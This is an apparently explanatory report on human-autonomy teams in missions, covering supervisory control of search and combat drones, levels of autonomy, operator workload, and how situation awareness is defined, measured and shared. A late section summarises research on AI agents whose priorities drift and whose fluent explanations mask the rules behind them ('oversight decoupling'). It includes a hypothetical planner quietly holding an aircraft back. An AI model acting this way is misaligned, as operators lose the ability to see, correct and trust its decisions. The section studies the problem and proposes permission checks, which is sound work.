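# Task Prioritisation and Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teams on Missions

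## What is a human-autonomy team, and what does a mission demand of it?

A human-autonomy team is at least one person and at least one autonomous system working interdependently towards a common goal. Examples include a fighter pilot who sends uncrewed aircraft ahead and a rescuer who directs several search drones. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses among courses of action under uncertainty. The operator is the person who sets its goals, supervises it and can step in. Together they carry out a mission, an operation with a goal, limited time and resources, and conditions that can change while it runs.

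The researchers who study these teams come mostly from psychology, robotics, computer science and human factors, the discipline concerned with how people work with machines. They draw on two older bodies of research, one on how people use automation and one on how people work with each other. Much of their disagreement comes from trying to combine the two.

### Automation, autonomy and teams

Automation carries out functions that someone has set in advance, whereas autonomy involves choice. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, adds that this choice has some goal-directed independence. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with two machines on which a pilot's life might depend: an autopilot, and an autonomous drone that replaces a trusted human wingman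 on a dangerous mission. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude and can easily check that it is doing its job. Lyons and colleagues expect the same pilot to recoil from the drone. Nobody can list beforehand everything the drone will do, so the pilot has to rely on it to respond to the threats that matter and to help when needed.

The line between automation and autonomy is less clear than the example suggests. Lyons and colleagues concede that all such machines run deterministic algorithms, so the distinction depends partly on who is judging. Adaptive automation can take over a task when sensors show that a person's state has crossed a threshold, yet it still counts as automation because a designer fixed both the threshold and the response, and it has no authority to decide when and where to operate. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered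 way*, object to the word "autonomy", which can refer to the person's independence, the machine's, or the degree of independence between them.

A useful test for mission planners is how much of the machine's behaviour the operator can predict from the instruction alone. "Hold this altitude" leaves the machine almost nothing to decide, while "search this hillside" leaves it to decide the route, the height and what counts as a find.

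The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have roles and responsibilities and come together to address a particular goal. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, gives a definition researchers can apply to experiments: two or more members work interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one of them is an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency. An operator with a capable machine is therefore not necessarily in a team with it. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) found 76 articles that met the criteria for their review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*.

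Other definitions are stricter. Lyons and colleagues require interdependence between the person and the machine, but also a machine that has high agency, communicates, conveys its intent and shares mental models with the person. Berretta and colleagues surveyed the wider literature on people and AI and found no consistent definition. Researchers still dispute whether a machine can ever be a teammate in the full human sense, but nearly everyone includes interdependence, which is the part with practical consequences on a mission. If the operator's next decision depends on what an aircraft finds, and the aircraft's next move depends on that decision, then a delay or an error on either side affects the other.

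### One operator and four aircraft

Suppose walkers are missing in a valley where a wildfire is spreading, and one operator supervises four uncrewed aircraft searching for them. Each aircraft can fly for 40 minutes but must reserve 10 for the return, which leaves 30 to fly out and search. If all four launch together, they have 120 minutes of useful flight between them, but the operator has only 30 minutes of attention to divide. An even split gives each aircraft seven and a half minutes and leaves none for the map, the radio or the fire crews.

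Nobody could steer four aircraft by hand on those terms, so the operator has to use supervisory control. The operator steps in occasionally to delegate tasks, while each machine runs its own control loop, sensing its surroundings and correcting its movements without waiting for a command. In *A Collaborative Approach for Surface Inspection Using Aerial Robots and Computer Vision*, for example, the operator tells an aerial robot which area to inspect and what exploration strategy to follow, then watches its behaviour while the robot sends back reports.

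This arrangement falls between remote control and full autonomy. *Towards Fully Autonomous UAVs* describes four modes of drone operation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A remotely controlled drone needs a pilot to fly it throughout. With a teleoperated drone, the operator uses feedback from onboard sensors to send control commands or intermediate goals, but the drone cannot avoid obstacles by itself. A semi-autonomous drone, like each of the four aircraft over the valley, can fly safely between listed points but needs a person for high-level planning and for decisions beyond its ability. A fully autonomous drone completes its task without human interaction.

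Within that mode, there is still a choice about how much of each decision to hand over. Engineers call this the level of autonomy, and a well-known scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, used four of these levels in an experiment in which each participant worked with four simulated drones. The drones found people on the ground, and a human or machine had to classify them as friendly, enemy or neutral. The same four levels could apply to a valley search in which a camera has picked up a warm shape among the trees.

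| Step | Level on the ten-point scale | What the aircraft's software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Photographs the shape and offers no opinion | Decides whether it is a walker |
| Advice | 4 | Suggests that it is a walker | Considers the suggestion and decides |
| Consent | 5 | Marks it as a walker, subject to approval | Confirms or changes the mark |
| Veto | 7 | Marks it as a walker and informs the operator | Can review the mark and change it |

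"Veto" is ambiguous. At level 6 of the scale, the operator has a limited time to stop an action before it happens. Rebensky and colleagues used level 7 for their veto condition, so the software acted first and the operator could correct the action afterwards. The difference hardly matters when the software marks a map, but if it sends an aircraft low through smoke, a correction may come too late.

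Levels of autonomy can also change during a flight and differ from one task to another. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), a drone that may start tracking a victim without confirmation has a higher level than one that must wait for it. The operator might grant that permission to a drone that has classified objects accurately, then withdraw it in weather that the drone's vision software was not trained for. The drone would still navigate by itself throughout.

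This is one reason to distrust a single number for a whole machine. In 2012 a US defence task force went further and recommended dropping the idea of levels of autonomy, according to *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020). It had reviewed many of the studies on levels that the Department of Defense had funded, and concluded that they were not much help in design. It objected that levels had drawn attention to the machine and away from the combination of machine and person. The steps in the table largely avoid this problem because each one specifies a job for both.

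### Workload and awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to that person's capacity. Handing decisions to a machine often reduces workload, but not always. Rebensky and colleagues point out that as machines take over more, the operator's work becomes less physical and more mental, and that watching several automated systems is itself a task. They cite simulated reconnaissance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. Even in a benign setting, workload stayed above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when the operator had to communicate.

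Too little workload is also harmful. Midwood argues that it can reduce a pilot's engagement, and so defines the goal as a range of workload in which the pilot has spare capacity but still follows what is going on. A search operator whose aircraft have needed no input for 20 minutes may be poorly prepared when one of them suddenly needs a decision.

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A mental model is a lasting understanding of how a system, task or teammate works, which a person uses to interpret and predict events. Situation awareness goes out of date faster. If an operator knows that an aircraft has 12 minutes left before it must turn back, that figure is wrong a minute later. The operator's mental model includes the fact that aircraft use more energy when they climb, which will still be true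 on the next mission. The operator needs both kinds of knowledge to see that an aircraft with 12 minutes left should not be searching the top of the ridge.

### Why missions are hard

Rebensky and colleagues list nine problems that earlier researchers found in missions with several drones, none of which is about keeping an aircraft in the air. The problems include overlapping tasks, unpredictable events, interruptions, displays that aren't tailored to the current task, and information that isn't ranked by importance.

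Time and energy are the most obvious limits on a mission. While an aircraft circles a doubtful shape, it cannot search ground that no camera has covered, and if the operator takes too long to decide, the 10-minute reserve forces the aircraft to go home. The operator in the valley cannot put off the question until tomorrow, as an office team usually can, because the fire will have moved by then.

Radio links can also fail. When an aircraft drops behind a ridge and loses its connection, the operator's information about it starts to go out of date, and the aircraft has only its last instructions to work from. It can't report a walker it finds, and the operator can't tell it if the search moves elsewhere. Midwood lists delays, degraded links, cyberattack and divergent objectives among the outside influences that can alter how a whole team behaves.

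Objectives can diverge even when a mission has no enemy. The operator wants to find the walkers quickly, which favours searching where they are most likely to be. The fire crews want to know where the flames are heading, which takes an aircraft off the search. Keeping all four aircraft safe favours turning back early. Each of these goals is reasonable, but they can call for three different uses of an aircraft with a few minutes to spare.

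The operator also sees only part of the scene, because looking closely at one of the four camera feeds means neglecting the other three. More data can make this worse. The National Academies warn that a heavy data load harms both each person's awareness and the team's, since information doesn't help if it doesn't reach the member who needs it. In the valley, one aircraft's camera may already have recorded smoke across the only path out while the operator is zooming in on a warm rock in another aircraft's feed.

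### Pilots and their drones

The US Air Force is about to put fighter pilots in a similar position. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, often called "loyal wingmen", are jet-powered, semi-autonomous drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, extend their sensors and weapons, and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face. In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force would not disclose the value of the contracts or the number of aircraft ordered. The service expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* puts the intended fleet at about 1,000.

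The Air Force is buying these aircraft separately from the software that will fly them. Six companies are in the software supplier pool, three of them have begun competing head-to-head, and the service plans to name a primary provider by summer 2027. The airframes have therefore gone into production before the Air Force has chosen the software that will largely determine how much supervision they need.

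In February 2026, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) described a flight in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an MQ-20, an older drone, through tactical manoeuvres, changes of waypoint, combat patrols and simulated engagements. In October an F-22 pilot similarly directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of one of the production designs. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the drone's onboard software interpreted and executed them, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. This is supervisory control from a cockpit, but the pilot supervised only one drone on each flight, so neither flight tested how a pilot divides attention among several.

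The question of levels is most acute for weapons. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July, the U.S. Air Force (2026) stressed that it had retained human oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" could mean that a person must approve each shot (consent) or only that a person can stop one (veto).

How many drones a pilot will command is still unclear. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) lists past suggestions ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported that in January 2025 the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said the jet could already control up to eight. On the same day, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said that fairly simple algorithms had cut pilots' workload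 enough for them to use more drones than planners had expected.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, sounded much less comfortable on 1 December 2026, when he told a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", as quoted by Trevithick. Cropsey compared the interface that pilots need to a mobile phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use, and said that decisions in the heat of battle must be largely intuitive.

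The two generals may both be right. Kunkel was talking about the effort of using the drones, and Cropsey about making sense of what all the connected sensors send back. Simple commands can reduce the effort of using the drones without making the sensor data easier to interpret. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found a similar split. One experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but could manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Neither general quantified pilots' workload, so their statements cannot show whether eight drones is a realistic number.

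Even with better flying software, the pilot and the search operator each face four problems that involve the whole team. The team has to know the situation, including where the fire will be by the time an aircraft arrives. It has to prioritise tasks when a possible sighting of a walker and an unsearched gully both need the only aircraft within reach. One person has to divide their attention among several machines, so any message from one machine can distract them from the others. And the team has to handle surprises, such as a wind change that closes the route home or a walker who turns up on ground the aircraft have already searched.

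## What is situation awareness, and can an operator and a machine share it?

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Most research on the subject still starts from this model, including much of the work that criticises it.

### Three levels in the valley

Suppose that, well into the search, the operator looks at the feed from the aircraft nearest a footbridge. At the level of perception, the operator notices separate facts: smoke is drifting towards the bridge, the edge of the fire is 900 metres from it, and the aircraft must turn back in 12 minutes.

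Comprehension means relating those facts to the goal. The bridge carries the only path out of the upper valley, so the fire is about to trap anyone there. The upper valley is now the most urgent of the several search areas.

Projection means estimating what will happen next. If the fire has advanced 300 metres in the last ten minutes and keeps that pace, it will reach the bridge in half an hour. The aircraft needs four minutes to get to the upper valley, and the walkers would need about 20 to come down to the bridge. That leaves six minutes to find them in time for them to walk out, although the aircraft could search for eight. If it hasn't found them within six minutes, the operator should be arranging another way to fetch them.

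An operator can fail at any of these points: by missing the smoke, by seeing it without remembering that the path crosses there, or by understanding all this and assuming that the bridge will stay open until evening. The distinction is useful to designers because the remedies differ. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest adding alerts when perception is poor, combining information when comprehension is poor, and adding predictive displays when projection is poor. (The Endsley in that trio is Tristan, not Mica.)

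The levels do not have to occur in strict order. Projection also guides perception, since an operator who expects the fire to reach the bridge will look at the bridge again sooner. A good mental model reduces how much the operator needs to perceive. Someone who knows that fire usually spreads faster uphill, for example, needs fewer cues to see where it is going. Endsley also distinguishes awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from the process of acquiring it and from the decision that follows, so an operator who understands the situation in the valley perfectly can still send the wrong aircraft.

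### What a team has to share

The example can be extended to include a leader of the fire crews, who is working on the hillside with a radio. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is narrower, and is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they both need to know.

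The operator and the crew leader both need to know where the fire is heading and whether the bridge is open. If one believes it is open and the other believes it is closed, the operator may direct walkers towards a path the crews have abandoned. Only the operator needs to know how many minutes each aircraft has left, and only the crew leader needs to know how much water is in the tanks. Sending the crew leader all four camera feeds would give them more shared knowledge, but it would distract the crew leader from the fire without helping anyone find the walkers.

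The same information can mean different things to two people who both need it. In the National Academies' example, weather matters to an air operations officer because of flight patterns and delays, and to an army officer because of troop positions and supply vehicles. They recommend a separate display for each role, with a way to view what a teammate sees and expects, and filters to switch that information off. In the valley, the crew leader might call up the operator's forecast for the bridge, look at it for a few seconds and close it.

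Shared awareness can also be wrong. If the operator and the crew leader both rely on a map that shows a second bridge, but a flood washed that bridge away last winter, they will agree that it is there and both be mistaken. A researcher who measures only how well two people agree will miss that kind of error.

### Does awareness belong to people or to the whole system?

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues developed the main rival account, distributed situation awareness, from 2006 onwards. They treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and devices, which emerges through exchanges of information they call transactions. On this view, the valley team's awareness includes the aircraft's battery reading, the marks on the map and the crew leader's knowledge of the wind, even if no single person knows all three. What matters is that each person or device has the information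 it needs when it needs it.

The group also doubts that two people can have the same awareness of anything, because each interprets facts through different experience and goals. It prefers to call their awareness compatible. When the wind changes, the operator sees a reason to move an aircraft and the crew leader sees a reason to move a hose. The team works well if these interpretations fit together.

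The accounts give different predictions of when a team will fail. If awareness belongs to individuals, a team whose members all answer questions about their own jobs correctly should usually do well, and a better display for the least aware member should help. If awareness belongs to the system, the same team may fail because a message came late or went to the wrong person, and people who each know little may succeed because the right facts move between them. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that in teams that include machines, poor communication or mismatched intentions can harm performance even when each operator's own awareness is high.

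An experiment to settle this would be hard to design, because Endsley's supporters can answer that anyone who needed a message and didn't get it lacked the awareness the job required, so the team's awareness was low after all. People in both camps apply the idea of situation awareness to machines, but they mean different things by it. The National Academies, which build on Endsley's model, want each machine to have situation awareness in the sense of an internal model of the situation. Stanton and Salmon's group holds that even a simple device can carry part of the system's awareness.

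The two approaches differ mainly in what a researcher examines. Suppose an aircraft's camera records smoke at the bridge and nobody acts on it. An investigator who follows Endsley asks what the operator knew and why they missed the smoke. One who follows Stanton and Salmon asks why the image never got beyond one camera feed. That is probably the better starting point after an accident, because it is less likely to end with blaming the operator. Endsley's approach is more useful when an engineer must choose between two displays, because it produces a score for each user.

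### The charge of circularity

Other critics object to the concept itself because they think it explains accidents in a circular way. Suppose an aircraft flies into smoke and the accident report concludes that the operator had lost situation awareness. If the investigators' only evidence for that loss is that the aircraft flew into smoke, they have given the failure a technical name without explaining it.

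In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised situation awareness as a folk model, meaning an everyday idea presented as science. Such a model explains one broad label by substituting another, can be applied to almost any case, and is hard to prove false.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain. If an experimenter asks the operator about the smoke before the aircraft reaches it, the flight may still go badly after a right answer or well after a wrong one. Enough such results would show that awareness does not predict performance. They also argued that awareness is distinct from choosing an action, so a bad choice is not in itself evidence of poor awareness.

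The reply works for experiments in which someone took the measurement in time, but it works for accident reports only if the investigators have independent evidence of what the operator knew, such as a radio call or a recording of where the operator was looking. Defenders of the concept who give this reply must also claim that their measures are sound and that the scores predict performance.

### Asking the operator

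The best-known measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't foresee, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels. In the valley, the experimenter might ask which aircraft has the least flying time left, whether the lower path is passable, and whether the fire will reach the bridge before the walkers could. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was true in the simulation.

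This gives an objective score for each level, but a real fire can't be paused for questions. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, add that the questions can change the awareness they measure. An operator who has just been asked about the bridge may watch it more closely for the rest of the session. The method also yields only a few snapshots, and someone has to analyse the task in detail before writing the questions.

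In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks one question at a time while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The experimenter often checks that the operator is ready before asking, and records how long a correct answer takes. The reasoning is that a person who knows where to find a fact is nearly as well placed as one who remembers it. However, each question adds a task, and operators who can delay answering will tend to do so until quieter moments, when their awareness is least at risk.

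The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to administer. After the session, operators rate the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The usual score is U − (D − S), which subtracts any demand beyond the supply from understanding. Its weakness is that an operator who never noticed the smoke has no reason to rate their understanding as low. Ratings also depend on memory, and people who know the mission went well may overrate their awareness. Senaratne and colleagues add that people judge themselves against the best and worst awareness they remember having, when the useful comparison is with what the mission required.

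Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi compared such methods in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together covered more than 477 studies and 38 measuring tools. There was little evidence that most of the tools were sound. SAGAT had the most evidence, and Moens and colleagues suggest it as current best practice, although it is difficult to use.

Much of the evidence in SAGAT's favour comes from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who invented the method. Endsley found that SAGAT, when used as intended, detected the differences in awareness that researchers expected 94% of the time, compared with 64% for SPAM. These figures assume that the researchers' expectations were right. If a new display made no difference to awareness, a method that correctly detected none would be counted as having failed. Endsley found no difference in how well the two methods predicted performance.

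### How well does awareness predict performance?

According to the National Academies, Endsley's meta-analysis found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, in fields that include military operations and military aviation. This is a count of successes, so its strength as a reply to Dekker and Hollnagel depends on how Endsley decided what was a success.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues examined that decision in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020). Endsley gave a paper the full score for prediction if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and statistically significant. A paper with one such result out of ten scored the same as a paper with all ten. Endsley then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations.

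The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test on 24 people would be significant about 41% of the time, and at least one of three independent tests would be significant about 79% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.41)³). If the true correlation were zero, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive on each test, about one paper in seven would still have at least one significant result and so receive full marks under the same scoring.

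Bakdash and colleagues could use 38 of the 46 papers on Endsley's list. These contained 241 correlations between situation awareness and performance, of which only 117 were significant in the expected direction. The average correlation was 0.46 in Endsley's analysis and fell to 0.29 when all 241 were included. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, so including all the correlations reduces that share from about 21% to about 8%.

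A broader 2021 meta-analysis led by Bakdash covered 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, but results varied widely, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60. The team warned that improving awareness might not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 results from 87 studies and reported a moderate positive association with performance.

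The defenders were right that the claim can be tested, but the evidence supports a weaker version of it than they hoped. Awareness goes with better performance on average, yet an engineer who raises operators' awareness scores still has to measure whether their missions go better.

The link between situation awareness and performance may look weak partly because researchers measure it with correlation, which describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (2021), Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues found a curved relationship between the accuracy of a team's awareness and its performance. When the relationship is curved, the same gain in awareness can improve performance much more at some levels of awareness than at others.

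### How much awareness is enough?

Senaratne and colleagues question whether more awareness is always better. They interviewed 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots on tasks such as search and rescue, mine inspection, apple picking and surgical training. All 16 agreed that the amount they needed to know changed during a mission. From the interviews, the researchers built a framework with a line for the operator's awareness over time and a band for the awareness the mission requires. The requirement is a band because learning something slightly early or late often does no harm.

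Fourteen of the interviewees said operators need more situation awareness when a task is critical or the surroundings are difficult, and eight said the need rises with the number of robots. It falls when robots work reliably by themselves, and five people said it also falls as a mission goes on and the operator learns what to expect. More autonomy usually reduces it too, but not for two people who had used a search robot that could change its own level of autonomy. They had to notice each change and judge whether it was sensible, and when they disagreed with a change, they could spend time switching control back and forth with the robot.

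The framework names five ways in which actual awareness can depart from what the mission requires.

| Failure | What happens | Example from the interviews | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The operator recognises a robot's need for help after a delay | Two robots tried to pass each other in a narrow tunnel while the operator was busy on another screen | Delayed action |
| Lost | The operator never recognises the need | Robots drove into a concrete pit while the operator concentrated on a different one | Missed action |
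| Inaccurate | The operator misreads the situation | An operator forced a slow robot up a rocky slope, where it rolled over and broke the drone on its back | Faulty or unnecessary action |
| Incomplete | The operator has only part of the picture | A drone flew backwards, and its operator understood why only after seeing the scan | Confusion |
| Excess | The operator follows more than the mission requires | No specific case | Needless load and fatigue |

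Late awareness was the most common failure in the interviews. It is also the easiest to quantify, as the time from when a robot needs help to when the operator realises it. If an aircraft in the valley needs a decision at minute 18 and the operator notices at minute 21, the delay has used up three of the aircraft's 30 minutes of useful flight.

The idea that an operator can have too much awareness has the least evidence. Three interviewees linked an unwillingness to delegate with trying to keep up with everything, but nobody described a mission that suffered from it. The idea is plausible, since an operator who reads every battery level every few seconds has less attention for the cameras. The sample was also narrow: 15 of the 16 interviewees were men, 14 worked in robotics research or engineering, and several had used the same systems. They know their robots unusually well, and a volunteer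 on a rescue team might need to know more, or different things.

The framework implies that an operator can close a gap either by learning more or by reducing what they need to know. When two robots got into trouble together, some interviewees stopped one and dealt with the other. An artist who carved large sculptures with a robot ran it at a quarter of its speed when unsure of what was happening. Both steps reduced what the operator had to know at that moment, though at first the operator learned nothing new. Both also take time, which is a serious drawback for the valley operator, because an aircraft keeps draining its battery while it circles and waits.

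Existing measures do not capture this well. A SAGAT score shows how many questions an operator got right, and careful experimenters ask only about things the operator ought to know at that point. But what the operator knows and what the mission requires them to know both change throughout a mission, and a few freezes cannot track those changes. Nobody yet has an independent way of determining what the mission requires.

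### What the machine needs on its side

The National Academies describe three models that a machine's software has to keep up to date for the machine to share awareness with its operator. The model of the task covers the current goals, the plan, the progress so far and who is doing what. In older systems the division of work was fixed, so an operator could learn it once, as part of a mental model. When jobs pass back and forth during a mission, who is doing each one, such as searching a gully, is part of the present situation, and both the operator and the machine have to keep track of it.

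The software's model of its teammate covers the operator's state and what the operator probably knows. If the operator hasn't opened an aircraft's camera feed for ten minutes, the software can reasonably treat the smoke at the bridge as news to the operator. The software's model of itself covers its performance and limits, so it can attach a realistic confidence to a sighting or ask for help before it fails. The National Academies call this self-awareness and add that the word doesn't imply any form of consciousness.

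The operator's and the machine's models of the situation also have to agree on the points that matter to the task, but they start out very different. The aircraft's software might represent a warm shape among the trees as pixels with a 60% probability of being a person, while the operator sees a rock that has been in the sun all day. Each may have information that the other lacks. Reconciling the two models depends partly on transparency, meaning how far the machine shows its reasons and expectations, and partly on shared mental models.

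The model of the teammate is the hardest of the three to supply with data. The software can't stop the mission to ask 18 questions, so researchers have tried to estimate awareness from measurements of the operator's body. Eye-tracking measures, such as how long and how often people looked at something, showed the most consistent association with SAGAT and SART scores in the earlier reviews that Sekkati and colleagues summarise. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, looked promising in a few studies. Heart rate and sweating responded to workload and stress, so a change in either may have little to do with awareness. Some of the studies had fewer than 20 participants, and only a minority of the studies compared the signals with an established measure of awareness.

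Better sensors also won't reveal whether an operator understands what they see. An eye tracker can show that the operator looked at the bridge, but not that they understood what the smoke there meant.

Smith and colleagues tested how well a combination of physiological signals could measure situation awareness. They fitted 31 people, most of them not pilots, with sensors for eye movements, EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, heart activity, breathing and sweating. Each person then spent 24 minutes on a NASA flight simulation, doing four jobs at once: watching dials, taking over from a failing autopilot, answering radio calls and balancing fuel between tanks. The simulation stopped 12 times, at intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and each time the person answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. A perception question might be whether a pump was on, a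 comprehension question whether a tank was filling, and a projection question whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty, averaged them over three successive stops, and built statistical models to predict these averages from the signals. They judged each model by Q², which measures accuracy on data the model has not seen. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average score, and a negative value means it does worse.

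| Signals and method | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensors in a single model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, with a separate prediction from each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracking and EEG only, combined in the same way | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Smith and colleagues also shuffled the scores 50 times, so that they no longer matched the signals, and rebuilt the models each time. None of the shuffled models did as well as the real ones, which is good evidence that the signals carry some information about awareness. The results for two sensors are also encouraging, because few operators would wear all six. But even the combined six-sensor model missed the total score by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, and Smith and colleagues accept that predictions of this quality may not yet be useful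 for stepping in during a real task.

The test was also easier than a real mission would be. Every participant's data went into both building and testing the models, so a model could do fairly well by picking up signals typical of people who usually score high. Neighbouring scores overlapped too, because each was an average over three stops. Shuffling breaks both of these connections, so it can't show how much they helped. A search team would want to know how well the models work for an operator whose data was not used to build them, but the experiment did not test this.

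### When the machine's goals can change

So far the machine's goals have been stable, even if its route was not, so any gap between the operator's picture and the machine's should shrink with practice. When one side does something the other didn't expect, both adjust. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this may stop working with AI agents. By this they mean systems, often built on large language models, that plan and act over many steps and revise their plans as they go.

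They describe such an agent as open-ended in three ways. Its course of action can change midway. Its explanations can be fluent without being well founded. And its priorities can shift between tasks because of a software update, a new tool or what it has stored from earlier exchanges. A person who understood the agent last week may therefore have an outdated picture of it.

Repeated exchanges might then make the two pictures diverge. The agent may revise its plan faster than the person can follow. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so the person accepts it and builds on it. The agent in turn adapts to the person's responses, which its own earlier suggestions helped to shape. Quick agreement may then be a bad sign, if it means that both sides settled on the first plan and stopped looking for faults in it.

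Lou and colleagues argue that a person and a machine most need to match on projection, the third of Endsley's levels. They use "projection congruence" for the degree to which the two expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. Suppose a planning agent assigns the four aircraft in the valley, and the operator has twice told it to keep them out of smoke. The agent now gives more weight to protecting aircraft than the operator intended, and it holds one back from the upper valley during the six minutes that matter. Questions about the present situation would not have revealed this mismatch, because the operator and the agent agree about where the fire is and how long each aircraft can fly.

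Lou and colleagues call a related danger "oversight decoupling". The operator sees sensible outputs and takes them as proof of being in control, but can no longer see the rules that produce them. More shared awareness of the mission environment would not solve this, so they propose requiring the agent to get fresh permission before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources that it can't recover, or hands part of the job to another system.

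Their paper is a commentary with no new data. It considers only one person and one agent, and much of the research behind it concerns advice and decisions in business. Its argument applies least to an aircraft whose goals and limits engineers fixed before take-off, and most to a planner that learns from its operator during the mission. To test it, researchers would have to record the operator's and the agent's forecasts and priorities at intervals and see whether the differences shrink or grow. Lou and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop a measure of this kind.

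## What must the operator and the machine know about each other?

Experienced crews often coordinate with very little talk. A theatre nurse, for example, has the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) explained this coordination by shared mental models, which are compatible understandings of the task and the team that let members anticipate one another. A shared mental model, unlike shared situation awareness, concerns what stays true from one mission to the next, such as how an aircraft behaves when smoke blocks its camera.

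### What the members of a team share

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 1993 chapter as covering both the task and the team. Knowledge of the task includes its goals, procedures, equipment and constraints, and knowledge of the team includes roles, norms and what each member can do. In the valley search, this knowledge might include the following.

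| Subject | What the operator should know about an aircraft | What the aircraft's software should record about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Its heat camera works badly over sun-warmed rock | The operator's screen shows one camera feed at full size |
| Task | It searches a gully from the bottom up | The operator closes a search area only after two passes |
| Roles | It may fly lower to inspect a shape but may not leave its area | Only the operator can move it to another area |
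| Teammate | It often marks sheep as walkers | The operator tends to miss messages while talking on the radio |

Team members' knowledge, like their awareness, need not overlap completely. Lindley and colleagues point out that members may even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

Researchers distinguish the similarity of two people's mental models from their accuracy. A common method is to ask each team member how closely pairs of concepts are related. Researchers then compare the members' ratings with each other to measure similarity, and with an expert's to measure accuracy. If the operator and the leader of the fire crews both rate "smoke" and "camera range" as unrelated, their ratings are similar but inaccurate. They will coordinate smoothly, but on a plan that sends an aircraft to search ground its camera can't see through the smoke.

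Whether an operator whose expectations match the machine's software is also right depends on the subject. The software determines what the aircraft will do when its battery runs low, so an operator who expects what the software is programmed to do will be right. But fire spreads regardless of how the software models it, so if an engineer programmed the model to use the same speed for fire moving uphill and downhill, an operator who expects the same will be wrong.

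The main benefit of a good shared model is that team members can send information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this "pushing" information, as opposed to "pulling" it by asking. Suppose the crew leader is about to drive to the footbridge. An operator who knows the crew's route can push a warning that smoke has reached the bridge. Without that warning, the crew leader would have to suspect a problem, ask about it and wait for an answer, which takes two messages instead of one.

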